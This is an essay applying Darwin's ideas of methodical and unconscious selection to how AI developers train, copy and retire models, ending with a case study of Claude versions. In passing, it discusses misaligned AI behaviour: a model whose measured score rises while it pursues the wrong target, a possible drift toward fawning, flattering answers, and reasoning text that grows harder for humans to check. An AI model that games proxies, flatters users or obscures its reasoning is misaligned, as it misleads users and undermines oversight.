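# AI developers as breeders: artificial selection and the reproduction of AI models

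## How breeders and AI developers choose the next generation

Artificial selection is the change in a population that results when people choose which of its members reproduce. Farmers and fanciers have bred sheep, pigeons, wheat and dogs this way, sometimes with a standard in mind, which Charles Darwin called methodical selection, and sometimes by keeping the animals they valued most, which he called unconscious selection. Companies that develop artificial intelligence make similar decisions. They train candidate models and discard most of them, run enormous numbers of copies of the ones they release, build new models on old ones, and eventually retire the old ones.

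The comparison predates computers. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, argued in an 1863 newspaper letter that machines were evolving under human care and might one day keep people as people keep horses and dogs. The current dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argued that competition among companies and armies would let natural selection determine which AI systems spread. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

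### What breeding requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Differential reproduction: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in what they contribute to later generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. None of them requires genes. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through Mendelian inheritance, the cytoplasm of the cell or culture. Scarcity isn't required either. A population of two bacterial strains that divide at different speeds will evolve even with a surplus of broth.

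*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) identifies several problems with the wording of Lewontin's conditions. The third condition requires reproductive success itself to be heritable, which is more than evolution needs. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Two of the paper's other points matter more for AI. First, variation does not have to be random, so selection can also work on variants that already tend to be useful. Second, the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, because preference and choice play a large part in many cases of "natural" selection too.

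Breeders can predict what their choices will do. The standard tool is the breeder's equation, which the American geneticist Jay Lush popularised in 1937:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population before selection. The response to selection, R, is the average of the offspring minus that same population average. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

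Suppose a flock averages 250 eggs a year and the breeder keeps parents that average 260, so S is 10. If h² is 0.3, R is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the daughters will average about 253. They do not inherit the other seven eggs of their parents' advantage because the best layers owed part of their records to things they do not pass on, such as good feed or good luck. An h² of 0.3 is realistic. *Genetic Architecture of Egg Production Traits in Chickens*, a review, puts the heritability of egg number generally between 0.17 and 0.36, which would make the gain 1.7 to 3.6 eggs.

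Cockerels lay no eggs, so a breeder can't select them on their own laying records. Each parent accounts for half of the response, so a breeder who picks hens on their records and cockerels at random gains 1.5 eggs instead of 3. To do better, the breeder has to judge the cockerels indirectly, for instance by how well their sisters lay. Keeping a smaller share of the birds also increases the response, but less than proportionally. According to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, keeping the best quarter of a normally distributed population gives an S of 1.27 standard deviations, and keeping only the best twentieth raises it to 2.06.

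The equation is an approximation. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that it assumes the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe directly, follow a normal distribution. It works well for one generation but less well over many, because selection gradually uses up or reshuffles the variation that h² measures.

### Making, copying and retiring a model

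A modern AI model is a neural network. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, distinguish it from other trained networks of the same design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they show the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training program uses a procedure called gradient descent. At each step, it measures how far the network's output was from the target, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that would. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like a useful assistant.

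Fine-tuning continues training on narrower material. Developers may supply examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check (for example, correct answers to math problems). Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then release it, either by publishing the weights for anyone to download or by selling access while keeping the weights on their own computers.

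Copying a model is cheap compared with training it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that a developer can spread the vast cost of one training run over millions of instances, which are running copies of the same model version. An instance normally leaves no offspring, because a conversation does not by itself change the weights. To change the model, the developer fine-tunes the weights again, which avoids the cost of a new pre-training run.

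Retiring a model version means withdrawing it from use. Hammond and colleagues mention that developers and users discard and replace models according to how they perform after release, and they treat this as a selection pressure that may become more important. Unlike a slaughtered animal, a retired model can be started again years later, unaltered, if the company has kept the file. A company that has published the weights cannot retire the model, because it cannot recall other people's copies.

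### Two channels of inheritance

A developer can make a successor by copying the old model's weights and training them further. The new model then starts with everything the old one learned, including faults that nobody noticed. The developer can instead start from random weights and reuse the old model's code, data, architecture and training procedure.

Hendrycks counts both as heredity because developers who train from scratch still reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. That seems right under Lewontin's broad wording, but copying weights is more exact than rerunning a recipe. If a version came out well partly because of a lucky random start, copying its weights keeps that advantage, while rerunning its recipe may lose it, much as the hen's daughters lost seven of the ten eggs. In the breeder's equation, exact copying has a heritability of 1. Rerunning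 a recipe has a lower heritability, which depends on how much of the difference between versions came from their recipes.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", belongs to the recipe channel because the teacher's outputs enter as data. A small amount of this data can be enough, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. The teacher may also belong to a competitor, whereas few breeders have had to worry about a rival breeding from an animal that never left their farm.

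A model that inherits its predecessor's weights can also start from exactly what the predecessor learned, whereas a hen does not pass on what she learned in her lifetime. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much it can speed up adaptation. In their mathematical model, the environment changes so that only one individual in 10,000 behaves in the way that works best. With selection alone, the population needed about 145 generations to remove 99% of its disadvantage. When the others could also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing the improvement on, it needed 22. When they also generated a new variant of themselves each generation before learning, it needed about 6.

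These numbers depend on the settings. The 145 mostly reflects how long a very rare type takes to become common, and the ranking is only guaranteed when learning is effective enough. Still, the result shows that AI models can change very fast from one version to the next without much selection.

### Four events that go by the name of selection

People who write about AI use "selection" for events at several levels, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

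| Level | What varies | What decides | What carries over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter update | Nothing; one set of weights changes | The calculated slope of the error | The adjusted weights |
| Choice of checkpoint | Saved copies of the weights | The developer's tests | The weights of the chosen copy |
| Release | Finished candidate versions | The company, on quality, cost and safety | The weights, in many instances, and often the recipe |
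| Market | Released versions from many companies | Customers, competitors and regulators | Mostly recipes and product ideas; weights if they are public |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during a training run. A developer who tests twenty checkpoints and deletes nineteen may be doing only half of what a breeder does. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another while nobody reproduces. The proportions of the two types change, but he thinks it largely right to deny that culling alone amounts to evolution by natural selection. By that standard, choosing a checkpoint becomes breeding once the developer trains a further model from the checkpoint it kept.

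Market selection raises a different difficulty. Hendrycks treats demand as fitness: a product that sells gets further investment, and competitors imitate it. Some products therefore succeed more than others, and later products resemble the successful ones. But a company that imitates a popular chatbot may take nothing from its weights, and possibly little from its training recipe. In that case, an idea for a product has spread, and people build models to carry it out.

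### Whether gradient descent is a kind of breeding

The most ambitious claims drawn from the breeding analogy concern parameter updates. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to natural selection. They note that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans invented contraception, and argue that developers who train a model towards a goal should likewise not expect the model to want that goal.

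Critics of this argument have proposed selective breeding as the better comparison. Unlike natural selection, which has no plan, the people who turned wolves into dogs controlled much of the setting and favoured animals that behaved well around humans, and they mostly succeeded in producing them. AI developers control even more. They choose the text, design the practice tasks and set the rewards, and they can favour behaviour that no unplanned environment would, much as breeders favoured very small dogs. The critics add that a language model can represent a complicated idea such as "what my developers intended", which a dog's genome cannot.

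The critics have the stronger argument about who sets the selection criterion, but that argument is weaker as reassurance. A model can represent its developers' intentions without acting on them, and a developer who is free to choose any criterion can choose a bad one. When Lo and Zhao gave the searching individuals in their model a slightly wrong target, more searching only led them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance kept improving.

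The analogy also gets the mechanism wrong. A breeder waits for useful variants to turn up and then multiplies them. Gradient descent calculates how to change the one model it has. There are no siblings, no parents that leave more offspring than others, and no rejects. Hammond and colleagues accordingly liken it to the biological development of a single organism, and compare evolution instead to the choices by developers, consumers and regulators that determine which models people use, ban or copy. (In the next paragraph they call gradient descent the most salient "selection pressure" on today's systems, so the word is slippery even in careful hands.)

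There is a serious case on the other side. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that under a handful of assumptions evolution becomes gradient descent in the limit, with the expected change in any trait following the gradient of fitness. The breeder's equation shows what he has in mind. Write β for the slope of relative reproductive success against the trait, V for the total variance of the trait, and V_A for the part of that variance that parents pass on. Then S = Vβ and h² = V_A/V, so that

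R = h²S = V_A × β

The population moves along the slope, by an amount that V_A sets. In its simplest form gradient descent changes a weight w by

Δw = −η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where η is a step size. (The minus sign is there because training goes down the slope of error and selection goes up the slope of fitness.) The two formulas do have the same shape. But V_A is a property of a population. In a flock of genetically identical hens it is zero, and no amount of choosing will improve the next generation. Gradient descent runs perfectly well on a single model, with a step size that a programmer typed in. The two processes can trace similar paths, and only one of them needs individuals that differ and reproduce.

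If models evolve under human selection, they evolve as developers and customers choose among versions and some versions leave successors, not through individual parameter updates. Whether this happens in a given case depends on what differed among the candidates, who or what chose between them, and whether the next generation resembled the chosen ones because it descended from them. Specific cases are needed to tell whether the models themselves meet these conditions, or whether engineers design each model afresh while something else, such as a recipe or a product idea, evolves.

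## Victorian pigeon and sheep breeders: planned and unplanned selection

Darwin began his case for evolution in *The Origin of Species* (1859) with domesticated plants and animals, because people could watch breeders change a flock but could not watch one wild species turn into another. Gregory's *Artificial Selection and Domestication* (2009) reports that Darwin kept as many as 90 pigeons at home and joined the societies of the fanciers, who bred the birds for show. Some fanciers were silk weavers from London's East End, as the anthropologist Feeley-Harnik notes. The fanciers' breeds differed so much that an ornithologist who found them in the wild would have classed them as separate species. Darwin argued that they all descended from one species, the rock pigeon, and that people had made the differences mainly by choosing which birds to mate.

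### Breeding to a standard

In *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), Darwin defined methodical selection as breeding towards a standard fixed in advance. Radick (2023), in *Origin's Chapter I*, describes the two-volume work as a huge enlargement of the *Origin*'s first chapter. Pigeon showing supplied some of Darwin's best examples. One prize-winner advised beginners who bred the short-faced almond tumbler to keep a goldfinch's head by them as a model for the beak. A Mr Wicking spent thirteen years putting a clean white head on an almond tumbler's body. Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but would need six for head and beak.

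The almond tumbler had five points of excellence, and the same prize-winner warned that beginners who went for all five at once ended up with nothing. His warning is plausible because, if the traits are unrelated, only about one bird in a thousand will be in the best quarter for all five.

Show judges could change a whole breed. When they decided that the Spanish cock's comb should stand upright, all the good birds had upright combs within four or five years. After they asked for beards, all 57 pens at an 1860 show had bearded birds. But judges only asked for traits that some birds already had. Darwin thought it important for breeders to keep large numbers, so that useful variants would turn up, and to look at them closely. He made fun of a writer who thought it lucky that the strawberry had begun to vary just when gardeners began to pay attention to it.

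Farmers applied the same methods to profitable traits. Graders in Saxony examined each merino lamb's wool on a table three times over several months, and bred only from the sheep that passed every inspection. A Mr Tollet tested his cows' milk and got a third more cheese from the herd within eight years. Progress was slower in other projects, such as French breeders' attempts to produce silkworms with white cocoons, where 65 generations of careful selection only reduced the number of yellow cocoons from 100 to 35 per thousand.

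### Choosing the best animals with no plan for the breed

Most people who keep animals have no such standard. Darwin's example was a man who keeps pointers, a kind of gun dog. The man gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from the best of his own, without wishing or expecting to change the breed. Darwin was sure that this habit, continued for centuries, would change it anyway.

He called this unconscious selection, which is a slightly misleading name because the man knows which dogs he prefers and probably hopes for puppies like them. But he has no goal for the breed as a whole. Radick thinks "deliberate" and "un-deliberate" selection would be clearer terms for modern readers.

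Darwin's best-known example of unplanned selection concerns sheep. Robert Bakewell, an eighteenth-century English breeder, had created the New Leicester, and two later breeders, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock bred purely from his stock. Darwin took the case from the livestock writer William Youatt, who reported that nobody who knew the subject suspected either man of bringing in outside blood in more than fifty years. Yet the two flocks had come to look like quite different varieties, which neither owner could have expected or even wanted. Radick attributes the difference to the two men having slightly different ideas of the standard they both wanted to keep up.

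A small difference in taste between Buckley and Burgess would have been enough to make their flocks diverge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sheep Buckley bred from weighed on average 1 kg more than his flock's average, and those Burgess bred from weighed 1 kg less than his. If the heritability of weight was 0.3, each flock's average would shift by 0.3 kg per generation, in opposite directions. With four years to a generation, the averages would be about 7 kg apart after fifty years, though neither owner would have noticed a change from one year to the next.

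But the Leicester flocks are weaker evidence than they look. Youatt was comparing the sheep's appearance, which differences in pasture or feeding could have affected. Two closed flocks will also drift apart by chance, because a limited number of rams father each generation. The owners' tastes probably contributed to the difference, but Youatt's account doesn't show how much.

Selection can also be partly planned and partly unplanned. Darwin pointed out that nobody would have tried to make a fantail before seeing a pigeon with an oddly developed tail. The first one may have had only fourteen slightly spread feathers. Someone liked it and bred from it, with no idea what its descendants would become, and fanciers wrote the show standard only after the breed existed. Darwin thought the modern bird would have astonished that first owner, who, judging by fanciers' habits, probably would not have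 admired it.

### Why Darwin needed the unplanned kind

Planned breeding showed how far selection could change an animal, but when Darwin wrote, breeders had practised it systematically for little more than 75 years, too short a time to explain most domestic breeds. Unplanned selection could have been going on for thousands of years, wherever people in a famine fed their useful dogs and let the others starve. Radick thinks this is why Darwin called unplanned selection the more important of the two.

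It also helped with a harder objection, that breeders control mating and nobody does that in the wild. *Conceptual Revision* (Gibson, 2025) describes how widely Darwin's contemporaries raised this objection. The geologist Adam Sedgwick insisted that domestic varieties were products of human design and could not exist in nature. The German naturalist Moritz Wagner argued that free crossing always destroys a new variety, so new species can form only in geographical isolation.

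Darwin answered that unconscious selection works without strict control. If many owners have roughly the same idea of a good animal and all try to breed from the best, the stock slowly improves despite much crossing with inferior animals. In a letter about Wagner's objection, he wrote that the English racehorse had improved this way, through continued selection of the fastest horses without any separation.

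He was right, according to the breeder's equation. The selection differential, S, depends on the average of all the parents. If the chosen animals are 10 units above the flock's average but make up only a fifth of the parents, and the rest are average, S falls from 10 to 2, and the flock still improves, but at a fifth of the speed.

This does not entirely refute Wagner. A whole breed can change while its members interbreed freely, as the racehorse did. Splitting one breed into two is harder, because every cross between the two groups makes them more alike. The Leicester flocks did split, but their owners had kept them apart for fifty years, the kind of isolation Wagner said was necessary.

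Darwin's readers also had to accept selection with nobody selecting. Burnett argues in *Savage selection* (2009) that Darwin led them to this idea gradually. The first chapter of the *Origin* moves from eminent breeders with a definite aim to the owner of pointers, then to people who save a favourite dog in a famine without a thought for its offspring. It then turns to half-domestic animals that find much of their own food, and here Darwin already speaks of natural selection. Burnett therefore sees artificial and natural selection as parts of a continuous spectrum, whereas most readers see an analogy between two separate things. He also notes that the spectrum relied on Victorian prejudice, since Darwin put the people of Tierra del Fuego at the low end and expected his readers to credit them with almost no foresight.

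Gregory also treats methodical, unconscious and natural selection as a continuum, but for a biological reason. All three work by the same mechanism and differ only in why some individuals reproduce more than others. This argument doesn't depend on Darwin's beliefs about the Fuegians.

### What breeders could not do

The analogy also had to account for a difference. Breeders had made a great many varieties and no undisputed new species. François Jules Pictet, whose hostile review Darwin thought the only quite fair one, doubted that selection could turn gills into lungs when no breeder had ever changed the essential nature of an organ. Even Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, argued in 1858 that domestic animals were too abnormal to support any conclusions about wild ones. (He had softened by 1889, when he gave domestication a chapter of its own.)

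*Darwin's Argument by Analogy* (White, Hodge and Radick, 2021) argues that Darwin's analogy is best understood as a proportion, a form that Aristotle analysed: breeders are to their livestock as the struggle for existence is to wild organisms. Both determine which individuals reproduce, but the struggle for existence is more discriminating and goes on for far longer. So if breeders can produce new varieties, the struggle for existence can produce new species.

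That conclusion follows only if nature is the stronger selector, so Darwin stressed the breeders' limitations. People choose animals for their own use or fancy, he wrote, and can hardly select anything they cannot see. In an unpublished 1842 sketch, which Gibson quotes, he also wrote that people are capricious, have bad judgment and are reluctant to destroy animals that fall short. Natural selection works for the organism's own good and can act on any inherited difference, internal or external, that affects survival and reproduction. On this view, the limits Pictet described were due to the breeders rather than to variation itself.

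Darwin overstated how far breeders are limited to selecting visible traits, as his own later examples show. Tollet selected cattle by testing their milk. Sugar-beet growers in France tested the density of the roots, saved the best for seed, and almost doubled the sugar yield. One poultry writer recommended buying two young brother cocks, eating one, and breeding from the other if the first tasted good. Breeders can select for any trait they can measure in an animal or its relatives. Darwin's other contrast with natural selection is more accurate. Breeders choose for their own purposes, and consider an animal's welfare only as far as it serves those purposes.

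In an essay of 1844, also unpublished at the time, Darwin imagined a Being who could see every internal difference and plan centuries ahead, and who could surely produce new species. Radick emphasizes this Being in his part of *Replies to the Critics* (White, Hodge and Radick 2022). He argues against Burnett that Darwin's reasoning from breeders to nature relies on "hyper-conscious" rather than unconscious selection.

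Radick is right that careless owners are weaker selectors than Sebright, so their example cannot explain why nature should be a stronger one. But the Being, as Gibson points out, does not appear in the *Origin*, while unconscious selection appears in several important places. Darwin seems to have needed unconscious selection to show that selection requires no plan, and the Being to show how much more a better selector than man could achieve.

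### Crossing and inbreeding

The account above relies on Darwin's description of breeding, which the historian Bert Theunissen argued in 2012 was inaccurate. Many nineteenth-century breeders thought that to make new varieties they needed not only selection but also crossing between breeds and inbreeding, the mating of close relatives. Darwin played down both techniques, partly because, in Gibson's summary of the criticism, he relied on pigeon fanciers such as William Tegetmeier, who prized purity, while livestock breeders such as Bakewell favoured crossing as a way to create breeds. Theunissen suspects that Darwin was eager to believe the fanciers because their methods gave him the perfect analogy for natural selection.

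Crossing brings new variants into a flock and can combine traits not found together in any single breed, which gives the breeder more to choose from. Inbreeding leaves animals with matching copies of more of their genes, so they breed true, but it often harms their health and fertility. In selection, the breeder chooses which animals to keep. A breeder may cross two breeds, pick the best offspring and mate them with their relatives, and nobody can tell from the resulting sheep how much each step contributed. If breeders could not have made their varieties without crossing and inbreeding, selection alone is less powerful than Darwin's examples suggest.

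Much of Darwin's writing supports the charge. In the *Origin* he claimed that all the best breeders strongly opposed crossing, except sometimes between closely related sub-breeds. All About Birds' *Darwin's Other Bird* quotes his letter to Thomas Huxley about an evening with pigeon fanciers in a London gin palace. Someone hinted that a Mr Bult had crossed his pouters with runts, a very large breed, to gain size. The fanciers shook their heads gravely, and Darwin took this as proof that crossing had done little to improve breeds. But Bult's pouters won many prizes. If the rumour was true, some of the best birds in England got their size from a cross, and the fanciers' reaction showed only that they expressed disapproval of crossing in each other's company.

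The English pointer is also an awkward example. Just after describing the man who breeds from his best dogs, Darwin says that the pointer had changed greatly in the previous century, and that people attributed this mainly to crosses with the foxhound. He was interested in the fact that the change had been gradual and unconscious. The pointer is a fair example of breeders' lack of foresight, but it is poor evidence of what selection can do by itself.

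Gibson suggests that Darwin's emphasis on unconscious selection, which allows plenty of crossing, is hard to square with a strictly anti-crossing view. This only partly answers Theunissen, because Darwin was arguing that selection could succeed despite crossing, whereas many breeders used crossing as a tool. In Radick's more modest reading of the *Origin*'s first chapter, crossing is a minor theme until the closing paragraph, where Darwin suddenly discusses it at length, as though he had just realised that he'd meant to say more about it. Darwin still ranks selection as by far the most powerful cause of change in the last sentence. In 1868 he credited the transformation of English pigs to rigorous selection "together with crossing", and acknowledged that crosses had helped to change several breeds of dog, but he still insisted that selection had governed the results.

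Gregory, writing before Theunissen's criticism appeared, thought the historical disputes mattered less than what biologists can learn from artificial selection today. That seems right, because a modern experimenter can compare a selected line with an unselected one and measure the difference, which is much better evidence than Youatt's opinion of two flocks.

### What to ask of other cases

A single scale from conscious to unconscious leaves some of this out. Poultry judges had an exact standard for a comb without necessarily knowing where the breed was heading. It is more useful to put three separate questions to any later case:

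- **Was there a standard fixed in advance?** The tumbler breeder with a goldfinch's head had one. The owner of pointers did not, and neither, probably, did the first cereal farmers. An AI company may have a standard for each release without having one for the whole line of models.
- **Did the choosers foresee the long-run result?** Wicking knew what he wanted thirteen years before he got it. Buckley and Burgess chose carefully every year and still ended up with something neither had intended.
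- **How much of the change came from selection, and how much from other techniques?** With the Leicester flocks, chance and pasture may account for part of it, and with the pointer, the foxhound. With an AI model, much of the change may come from further training instead of from the choice between versions.

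## One company's line of models: how Claude versions are trained, copied and retired

Anthropic first offered a Claude model to the public in March 2023. It publishes a standard for the models' behaviour, long test reports on major new versions and a dated list of the versions it has withdrawn. Outsiders can therefore follow many of its choices, but they can learn much less about which versions descend from which.

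### Three and a half years of versions

In early 2024 a third generation replaced Claude 1 and Claude 2. It came in three sizes: Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large). In 2026 Anthropic added a more capable class above Opus. It gave the first of these models, Mythos Preview, to a small group of partners in April. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, then an intermediate 5.1, and then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to approved organisations that need its abilities in those fields.

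Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is a running list of withdrawn models and their retirement dates. Most model identifiers also contain the date of the saved weights, which can be a week or two before release. The lifetimes below are counted from that date, so they are slightly too long.

| Version | Date on the weights | Retirement date | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 676 |
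| Sonnet 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 21 Jul 2025 | 508 |
| Haiku 3 | 7 Mar 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 774 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 495 |
| Sonnet 3.5, revised | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 371 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 22 Oct 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | 485 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 365 |
| Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 397 |
| Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 397 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 |
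| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 |

The median lifetime is 427 days, or 14 months. That fits Anthropic's statement on a help page that it has deprecated most models about a year after release, because deprecation, the advance notice, comes at least 60 days before retirement. Lifetimes seem to be getting shorter. The three versions from early 2024 lasted 21 months on average, and the five from 2025 lasted 13. Part of that fall is an artefact, because 2025 versions that are still running, such as Haiku 4.5, can't appear in the table yet.

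Anthropic releases new Claude versions much faster than it retires old ones, so several generations run at the same time, like ewes of different ages in a flock. Fable, for example, went from 5 to 5.2 in five months. Anthropic appears to set each model's earliest retirement date a year after release, which would mean it released four models in seven weeks: Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The number of releases does not show how many training runs there were, because a company can fine-tune one base model into several products.

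### A line without a pedigree

Claude has no public equivalent of the herd book, where a breeder can look up an animal's parents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is a test report of more than 240 pages, but it covers the training data in a few paragraphs. The data consisted of public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by "other models", which Anthropic does not name. If those models were earlier Claudes, Mythos Preview inherited something from its own line through its training data. If another company made them, the case is closer to crossing two breeds, such as the pointer and the foxhound.

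The same account of training does not mention whether the weights started as random numbers or as a copy of an earlier Claude's. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) described the data in almost identical words in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and again left out the starting point. Version numbers are poor evidence of it, because a developer can give consecutive numbers to models that it pre-trained separately. Fable 5.2, which the company calls an upgrade, could be Fable 5.1 with further training or a separately pre-trained model.

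The rejected candidates' scores are missing too. Anthropic tests several snapshots (its word for checkpoints) during a training run, but the published results come from the final one unless the card states otherwise. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate a selection differential, which requires scores for all the candidates.

### Who decides, and by what criterion

Anthropic's management decides what to train. Part of its criterion is written down in what the company calls Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants the models to behave. After pre-training, developers fine-tune each model to match that description. The rest of the criterion is commercial and technical ability. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the new version with its predecessor on tests of coding, business tasks, robotics and science. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on one coding test, up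 from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and 41.3% on an index of paid freelance projects, up from 17.9%. The company chooses which tests to publish, but the list is still a fair guide to what it is trying to improve.

Anthropic decides separately whether to release a finished candidate, as it did with Mythos Preview. It held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, from 24 February 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. It was also the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, by essentially all of the company's measures, but Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave access to a few partners for defensive security work. The company's formal safety policy did not require this restriction, so management was applying a criterion beyond the written one.

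Two months later the company released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this turnaround with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The new weights were no safer, since Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyberattack tasks and slightly worse on alignment, where Anthropic rated it about level with Opus 4.8. The main change was in the filters, which detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic was therefore selecting a combination of weights and filters, of which only the weights could pass directly to a successor.

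Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation in the Claude app, and said it was working on the problem in training for later releases. Changing the system prompt does not alter the model itself, so later models could still inherit the problem. Similarly, a breeder who trims a rooster's comb before a show changes how the bird looks but not the comb its chicks will inherit.

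The experts who run the tests write up their findings, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. Anthropic does not always control who can use its models, though. In mid-June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at first barring foreign nationals from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after talks in which the government sought assurances about US interests.

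Customers help determine which version gets the most computing power for running it by choosing a model, and Anthropic influences their choice through prices and recommendations. It cut the price of Fable by a fifth with version 5.2, to $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, but it advises people to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, remain in use partly because they are less capable. In most Claude applications, Fable's filters send suspicious security requests to Opus 4.8 and suspicious biology requests to Opus 5.

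Anthropic does not publish how it divides computing power among Claude versions, so nobody outside the company can rank them by number of instances. That number would also be a poor guide to succession, because a model can run in millions of instances and leave no successor. Mythos Preview, which only a few partners use outside the company, could still supply data, methods or weights to every later Claude model.

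The company's last decision is which models to withdraw. It says it retires old models because they occupy chips that new ones need, but capacity alone does not explain the order of retirement. Opus 3 was larger than Sonnet 3 and its weights carry the same date, yet it stayed in service five and a half months longer. This is probably because a better Sonnet came out within four months, while the next Opus took more than a year. Haiku 3 stayed in service two months longer than its successor, Haiku 3.5.

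For the newer versions, retirement looks more like a rule about age. All five 2025 versions in the table lasted 12 to 14 months. A breeder who culls only by age does little to select among animals of the same age, since the ones removed are no worse than the rest. Retirement also comes too late to matter much, because by then Anthropic has usually trained the next versions, which already have whatever they inherited from the old one.

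### A written standard and unwritten habits

The constitution is a standard fixed in advance, and Anthropic uses it both as a target in training and as a test of the finished model. This is as close to methodical selection as anything the poultry judges did. The release tests are part of this selection too, and they cover far more than the almond tumbler's five points, including chemical and biological risk, cyberattack skills, resistance to manipulation and honesty. The prize-winner's warning about trying for all the points at once seems to hold for models. Mythos 5 gained in ability, stayed about level with Opus 4.8 on alignment and did worse on self-harm.

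Anthropic revises the constitution, so the standard is fixed for only one release at a time, and the company has no written standard for the whole line. Anthropic also does much of the work of meeting the standard through fine-tuning, which alters a single model. This process becomes methodical selection in Darwin's sense only when the company uses the standard to choose among snapshots or versions and then builds on the one it chose.

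Unconscious selection is harder to find. One possible source is the crowd workers Anthropic pays to choose between answers, each judging one exchange. If most of them slightly prefer longer or more flattering answers, ten generations of such choices could produce a chatty or fawning model that no worker asked for, much as Buckley and Burgess ended up with sheep that neither had intended. But the system cards list "preference selection" among the workers' tasks without giving their instructions or results. If the ratings are used only for fine-tuning, their effect is training rather than selection.

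Recommending a model could have a similar effect. If most customers use Opus 5.5 because Anthropic suggests it, the company will learn most about that version and may build on it for that reason, just as the owner of pointers bred from the dogs he happened to have. Reusing data and methods that worked before is a third route, and probably the most powerful, because a developer who changes ten things and gets a better model has little reason to find out which of the ten to drop. Anthropic has published nothing that shows how much either practice has shaped Claude.

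The company has published evidence of changes that nobody seems to have wanted. The reasoning text that Mythos 5 writes before answering is denser and has more jargon than that of earlier models, which makes it harder for people to check. The model also expresses unusual doubt about its self-reports and has a stronger preference for creative tasks than Opus 4.8 does. In the card for Mythos Preview, the company wrote that formal tests often miss a model's overall character, and it added a section of staff impressions to capture some of it.

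Claude versions differ in ways that the written standard doesn't cover, and a test score may not predict how a model's character holds up in unfamiliar situations. Unconscious selection could act on such differences, but they don't show that it has, because reinforcement learning, new data or chance could also have produced differences such as the use of jargon. A better test would compare the discarded snapshots with the chosen ones on traits that nobody was scoring. If the chosen ones were consistently more verbose, for example, that would be evidence of unconscious selection. Anthropic may well have the files to do this.

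### Retirement without extinction

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term. It hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* identifies Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, as the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process.

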